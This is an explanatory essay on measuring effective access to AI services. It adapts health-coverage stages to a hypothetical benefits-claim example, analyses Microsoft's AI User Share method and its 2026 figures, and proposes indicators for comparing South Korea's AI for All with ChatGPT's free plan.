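Suppose a city offers a free AI service to 1,000 residents who qualify for a heating allowance but haven't claimed it. Each resident's task is to file a complete and correct claim before the deadline. A benefits officer checks each claim without knowing how it was prepared.

| Stage | Who counts | People | Share of the 1,000 | Share kept from the stage before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
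| Availability | The city offers them the service | 1,000 | 100% | |
| Accessibility | They have a device, a connection and the time | 800 | 80% | 80% |
| Acceptability | They are willing to use it for this claim | 600 | 60% | 75% |
| Contact | They use it | 400 | 40% | 67% |
| Effectiveness | They file a correct claim in time | 180 | 18% | 45% |

The city could truthfully report nominal access of 100%, use of 40% or effective coverage of 18%. The formula also gives 18% for effective coverage, since U ÷ N (0.40) times Q (0.45) is 0.18.

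The last stage loses more than half of the people who reach it, although the 220 who drop out there are only slightly more than the 200 who drop out at each of the middle stages. If the city gave everyone a device and a connection and nothing else changed, 225 people would file correct claims instead of 180. If it instead improved the service so that 70% of users succeeded, 280 would.

Fixing one stage still leaves most people without a claim, because the shares kept at each stage multiply. Even if the service kept 90% of people at each of the four stages, only 66% would reach the end. Karim and de Savigny credit the Swiss epidemiologist Marcel Tanner and a co-author with the point that improving one or two stages does little for the final result. They also report that health studies often find effective coverage below 20% for treatments that work more than 80% of the time in trials, so the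 invented 18% is not unusually low by medical standards.

### What happens with real services

*Bottleneck analysis of maternal and newborn health services* put the availability of antenatal care in hard-to-reach parts of Bangladesh at 75%. About 50% of the women lived within an hour of a suitable facility, and 34% used the care. Under 14% got adequate coverage, and effective coverage was 0%. Measuring only availability would have made the service look fairly good.

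Effective coverage can also vary a lot between services in the same place. *Evaluating health service coverage in Ghana's Volta Region* (Sheff, Bawah and colleagues, 2020) examined childhood vaccination and antenatal care in seven districts. About 77% of children had all their basic vaccines, but only 24% of women got the full minimum package of antenatal care at a local clinic or health centre. A vaccination takes a minute, while antenatal care requires many tests and conversations over several months. The effective coverage of AI services probably varies in a similar way between explaining a letter and seeing a claim through to payment, so a good score on one task shouldn't be used to represent all of them.

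In the Ghanaian figures, about 66% of women went to a local facility for their first antenatal visit, but 70% went to one for at least four visits. The share can't rise from one stage to the next in a true sequence. Amouzou, Leslie and colleagues (2019) explain in *Advances in the measurement of coverage for RMNCH and nutrition* that this can happen when researchers measure each stage separately, because someone can succeed at a later step without completing the one before. A study of AI access should avoid this by following the same people from start to finish.

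Measuring effective access also requires deciding who has a need. *Effective Coverage* (Ng, Fullman and colleagues, 2014) describes two ways to do this in medicine. Researchers can count everyone in a group as needing a service, such as antenatal care for all pregnant women, or they can test people for a condition. For AI, the first way would mean counting everyone who has to file a tax return as needing help with it. The second would mean checking people's circumstances, for example to find those who qualify for an allowance but don't claim it. Neither way requires people to know that AI could help them.

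Mexico's health ministry adopted effective coverage in 2001 and measured a selection of services in each state because it could not measure them all. This let it see where many people were treated for high blood pressure but did not get the benefit they should have. A government could likewise measure effective access to AI using a dozen tasks, such as claiming a benefit, appealing a fine and preparing a small firm's accounts, and replace some of them each year as people's needs change.

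### Refusal and exclusion

Effective coverage understates effective access in one respect. It counts only people who used the service and succeeded, so it leaves out those who could have done so but chose not to.

In the example, 400 people could reach the service but didn't use it. Tanahashi's stages don't separate people who freely chose not to use a service from people who were deterred. Koller and colleagues list discrimination by staff, fear of a breach of confidentiality and having better things to do all as barriers at the acceptability stage. Amouzou and colleagues likewise group people who expect bad care with people who prefer another kind of healer, although only some of these people have what they want.

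Suppose researchers interview all 400.

| Reason for not using the service | People | Choice or exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred to claim without AI | 120 | Probably choice |
| Feared that their financial details would leak | 70 | Exclusion, if a private service would change their minds |
| Thought AI couldn't help with a claim | 50 | Unclear until they have seen it done |
| Couldn't get past the sign-up page or ran out of time | 160 | Exclusion |

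The researchers then ask the 120 who preferred to claim without AI to try the service on a practice claim, and 60 of them succeed. Those 60 had a real option and turned it down. Adding them to the 180 who filed correct claims brings effective access to 240 people, or 24%. The other 60 don't count, because they couldn't have used the service successfully even if they had wanted to.

People don't always give their real reasons for not using AI. A man who reads poorly may tell an interviewer that he isn't interested. Researchers can check by removing an obstacle and seeing whether people start using the service. They could randomly choose half of the non-users and offer them a private account and an hour with a librarian. If 30% of that half then used the service, compared with 10% of the rest, the offer would have led about a fifth of those who received it to use the service. At least that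 share had been excluded, since a librarian can't remove every obstacle.

Some of the 200 people who can't reach the service at all might not want it even if they could. They still lack effective access, because they can't choose whether to use it.

### How Microsoft estimates AI use

The broadest regular figures on AI use come from Microsoft, whose AI User Share estimates how many people aged 15 to 64 in each country use generative AI. It measures contact, Tanahashi's fourth stage. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, explain the method, which multiplies three numbers:

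AI User Share = share of Microsoft users who use AI × share of people with a computer or tablet × adjustment for phones

For the first number, Microsoft uses diagnostic data from Windows computers whose owners share it to see who visited any of a list of AI sites, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek. It leaves out people who were active for less than 90 minutes in the month, since they may do most of their browsing elsewhere. The second number comes from the count of active Windows devices and Windows' market share. Microsoft rescales it so that even the countries with the fewest devices get a value of at least 0.1. For phones, Microsoft uses each country's ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic.

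Suppose 30% of a country's Windows users visit AI sites and the device figure is 0.4. Then 12% of working-age people use AI on a computer. If mobile traffic is 1.5 times desktop traffic, Microsoft assumes that 18% use AI on a phone. It also assumes that using AI on one device makes a person no more or less likely to use it on the other, so 2.2% use both. Counting those people once gives a total of 27.8%.

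Misra and colleagues accept that the real overlap is probably larger and that the total may be slightly too high. In the extreme case, where everyone who uses AI on a computer also uses it on a phone, the total in this example would be only 18%.

Other adjustments make some national figures less informative than they look. Where few people share their data, Microsoft mixes the country's result with the world average. If 40% of a country's sampled users use AI, the world average is 20% and people share data at half the usual rate, Microsoft works with 30%. Data is thin for Russia, Iran and, to some extent, China. Microsoft also gives a regional average to countries with too little data, so Nigeria and Ghana had the same share in 2025, 8.71%. If a national programme raised AI use in Nigeria, part of the increase would appear in Ghana's figure.

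Some of the method's more striking results need care for the same reason. Misra and colleagues divide AI use by internet use to estimate the share of internet users who use AI. Among the 15 least connected countries with their own estimates, the average was 23%, compared with 20% in the others. In Zambia it was 34%, although only 12% of the whole working-age population used AI. They conclude that the main obstacle in these countries is getting online, not a lack of interest. That is plausible, but people who are online in a poorly connected country are probably richer and better educated than those who aren't. For Burundi, the same division gives 55%, close to Singapore's 61%, but it divides an East African average for AI use by Burundi's own very low internet use, so the result is weak evidence about Burundians.

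Most importantly, the measure has no stage for quality of use. It counts someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe, someone who runs twenty agents, and someone who tries to prepare a benefits claim and gives up as one user each.

### The 2026 figures

Microsoft published its second-quarter figures in September. IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026) gives them for the world and for the Global North and South, roughly the richer and poorer countries. The earlier columns come from Microsoft's first-quarter report.

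| | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 15.1% | 16.3% | 17.8% | 18.8% |
| Global North | 22.9% | 24.7% | 27.5% | 28.8% |
| Global South | 13.1% | 14.1% | 15.4% | 16.2% |
| Gap in percentage points | 9.8 | 10.6 | 12.1 | 12.6 |
| North's share ÷ South's share | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.79 | 1.78 |

The gap grew by half a point between the first and second quarters of 2026, but the ratio only moved from 1.79 to 1.78, a change that rounding alone could explain. When two groups grow at the same percentage rate, the larger one gains more points. Here the South grew slightly faster in proportion, by 5.2% compared with 4.7% in the North.

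Microsoft emphasises the widening gap, but a company that wanted to look good could quote the ratio instead. The gap in points is better for estimating how many people are missing out, while the ratio is better for comparing how fast AI is spreading. Neither measures whether the South's new users get as much done as the North's.

Microsoft's first-quarter report also sets AI use beside some of the things it depends on.

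| | Global North | Global South |
|---|---|---|
| Have electricity | 98.1% | 88.9% |
| Use the internet | 90.1% | 65.7% |
| Have basic digital skills | 70.1% | 48.2% |
| Use AI | 27.5% | 15.4% |

Two steps account for most of the difference between North and South. Among people with electricity, about 92% in the North use the internet, compared with 74% in the South. Among people with basic digital skills, about 39% in the North use AI, compared with 32% in the South. So connecting people would help a great deal, but a sizeable gap would remain among people who already have the skills. These comparisons are rough because the numbers come from different surveys, which don't all cover the same ages.

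National rankings have the same limits. The Thai news site RYT9 (2026) reports that the United Arab Emirates led in the second quarter with 73.3%, while Thailand had 13.4%. The UAE has far more users for its size, but a test of the same dozen tasks in both countries might find a smaller or larger difference in what users accomplish.

### Indicators that would expose nominal access

The left column of the next table lists numbers that can look excellent even when few people have effective access. The table pairs each with another number that would reveal the problem.

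| Number that can look good | Indicator that would expose a gap | Who holds the data | How someone could game the indicator | Is it public today? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People eligible | Task completion by income and language | Independent testers, once they have run the tests | Choose easy tasks or confident testers | Some test scores by language, but apparently nothing by users' income |
| Countries served | Full cost as a share of income | Companies have the prices, and statistics offices have the incomes | Use average income, or leave out phones and data | Yes, for anyone who combines the figures |
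| Accounts | Performance gap between free and premium plans | The company, or anyone who tests both plans | Pick a test so easy that both plans pass | Scores for many models, but seldom for plans |
| Licences | Share of tasks that a cap or an outage interrupts | The company | Switch people to a weaker model instead of stopping them | Many outages, but not how often people reach a cap |
| Monthly users | Distribution of inference compute | The company | Count tokens without separating weak models from strong ones | A few figures |
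| People approved for restricted models | Refusals, and the results of appeals | The company | Give vague answers instead of refusing, or discourage people from applying | A few averages for refusals, and apparently nothing on appeals |
| Number of providers | Share of users who can switch and carry on working | Users, if a regulator tests them | Offer a download that no rival's system can read | Apparently not |

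The numbers on the left are even easier to inflate. A government can make millions of people eligible by changing a rule, before buying any chips. A company can list a country as served even if its model handles the country's main language badly. It can also count anyone who sends one message as a monthly user, or sell an employer 10,000 licences that most staff never use. Companies and governments hold these numbers and choose when to publish them.

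Task completion is the most important indicator because it comes closest to the definition of effective access. It is also the most expensive, since somebody has to recruit people, watch them work and mark the results. An overall average would hide differences between groups. If 80% of well-paid English speakers and 20% of poor Odia speakers finish a task, a sample with equal numbers of each has a completion rate of 50%, the same as if half of each group had finished.

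Measuring the gap between free and premium plans requires testing the whole plans, including their usual limits, not just the models behind them. If the free plan completes 62 of 100 benefit claims and the premium plan completes 88, the gap is 26 points. A company could close that gap by making the premium plan worse, so the free plan's score matters more than the gap.

Measuring interruptions as a share of all sessions can understate their effect. Suppose a company records 1,000 sessions in a day, of which 950 are short chats and 50 are long jobs by agents. A cap stops 30 of the long jobs and none of the chats. The company can report that the cap affects 3% of sessions, although it stops 60% of the long jobs, which are the ones people could least easily do themselves. Average refusal rates can mislead in the same way.

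The calculation in the section on cost can measure affordability, provided it uses the incomes of poor households as well as the national average. To test whether people can switch providers, a regulator could ask 100 users to move to a new one and finish a task they started with the old one.

The distribution of inference compute is the best indicator of power. If 900 of a service's 1,000 users each use one unit of computation a month, 90 use 20 units each and ten use 1,000 units each, the top 1% use 79% of the computation and the bottom 90% use 7%. Some of the 900 may need no more than they have, so an unequal distribution doesn't prove that anyone lacks access. It is a warning sign when the people at the bottom also hit caps or leave tasks unfinished. A company should include its own staff in the figures, because they may use more than any customer.

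### Getting data that people can trust

Company logs alone can't supply most of these indicators. Ng and colleagues describe the same problem in health care, where clinic records show who got a treatment but often not who needed it. The records also leave out many of the poorest people, who rarely visit clinics. Household surveys cover these gaps better, but governments run them only every few years, so many health researchers combine surveys with clinic records.

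AI companies have detailed records of use, but they don't know how many people never signed up, and they usually can't see whether a claim succeeded after the user copied it out of the chat. Researchers can find out both by surveying a random sample of the population. They could ask people about their needs and incomes, then ask those who use AI for permission to link their answers to a summary of their use. Researchers could do this without reading anyone's conversations or telling the company anyone's income.

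Someone outside the company selling the service also has to measure its quality. *High-quality health systems in the Sustainable Development Goals era* reports that in India, living near a well-resourced hospital was associated with lower mortality from acute abdominal conditions, but living near a lower-quality hospital was not. A map of hospitals would have shown both groups as covered. An independent tester could check AI services with tasks it keeps secret and changes regularly, so that developers can't train a model to pass them. Testers should use ordinary accounts without telling the company, because a company that recognised them could give them its best model.

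### Applying the table to South Korea and ChatGPT

South Korea's free national service, AI for All, starts on 15 December 2026, so nobody can know yet how well it works for the public. ChatGPT's free plan has existed for years, but several of its cells are still empty.

| Indicator | AI for All | ChatGPT's free plan |
|---|---|---|
| Number that looks good | All 52 million residents are eligible | Unlimited text chat |
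| Task completion by income and language | Unknown until people have used it | Unknown by income |
| Gap with premium plans | The minister says quality matches global companies, but apparently hasn't named a test | Subscribers get more reliable answers, but the size of the gap is unknown |
| Cost as a share of income | Basic functions are free, apart from the phone and any data. The price of later agents is unknown | Free apart from the phone and data, with advertisements for some users |
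| Caps and outages | The government promises no usage limits. Performance on a busy day is unknown | No cap on text, but caps on images and voice. How many people reach them is unknown |
| Refusals and appeals | Unknown | No separate figures for free users appear to be public |
| Ability to switch | Three consortia will offer services. Whether users can move their records between them is unknown | Rivals have free plans, but how well users' work carries over is unknown |
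| Distribution of compute | The number of chips on loan is public. Use per person is unknown | Unknown for free users |

The Korean government could fill in the most important cell fairly cheaply. The service will help people obtain official certificates, which the state itself issues, so the government can see both who asked for help and who got the right document. If it also surveyed people who needed a certificate but never tried the service, it could calculate effective coverage for that task within months. OpenAI can't do the same for ChatGPT, because it doesn't run the tax office or court that receives a user's appeal. It would have to ask users what happened or pay testers to carry out whole tasks.

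South Korea should publish separate results for the app, the phone line and text messages. Suppose 70% of app users get the right certificate but only 25% of callers do. The app will probably have far more users, so an overall average would hide the failure of the phone line, which is meant for people who struggle with apps.

Microsoft's figures won't be enough to judge whether the programme works. According to IT之家, the share of working-age South Koreans who use AI rose from 37.1% to 40.6% in the second quarter, well before the launch, so a further rise next year might have happened without the programme. The measure also excludes people over 64, and a Windows computer doesn't record calls made from an ordinary phone. KakaoTalk, the messaging app that will carry one of the chatbots, wasn't on the 2025 list of AI sites and apps that Misra and colleagues published. The programme could therefore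 succeed with many of the older people it hopes to reach without raising Microsoft's figure.

A fairer test would compare people who got help with similar people who didn't. Everyone becomes eligible on the same day, so researchers can't make one group wait for the service. But they could phone a random half of a sample of older residents, show them how to use the service, and check three months later how many in each half had obtained a certificate or a benefit they were due. If the two halves did equally well because most people managed by themselves, the service would be easy to reach and use. If both did badly, a free service and a phone call would not have been enough.
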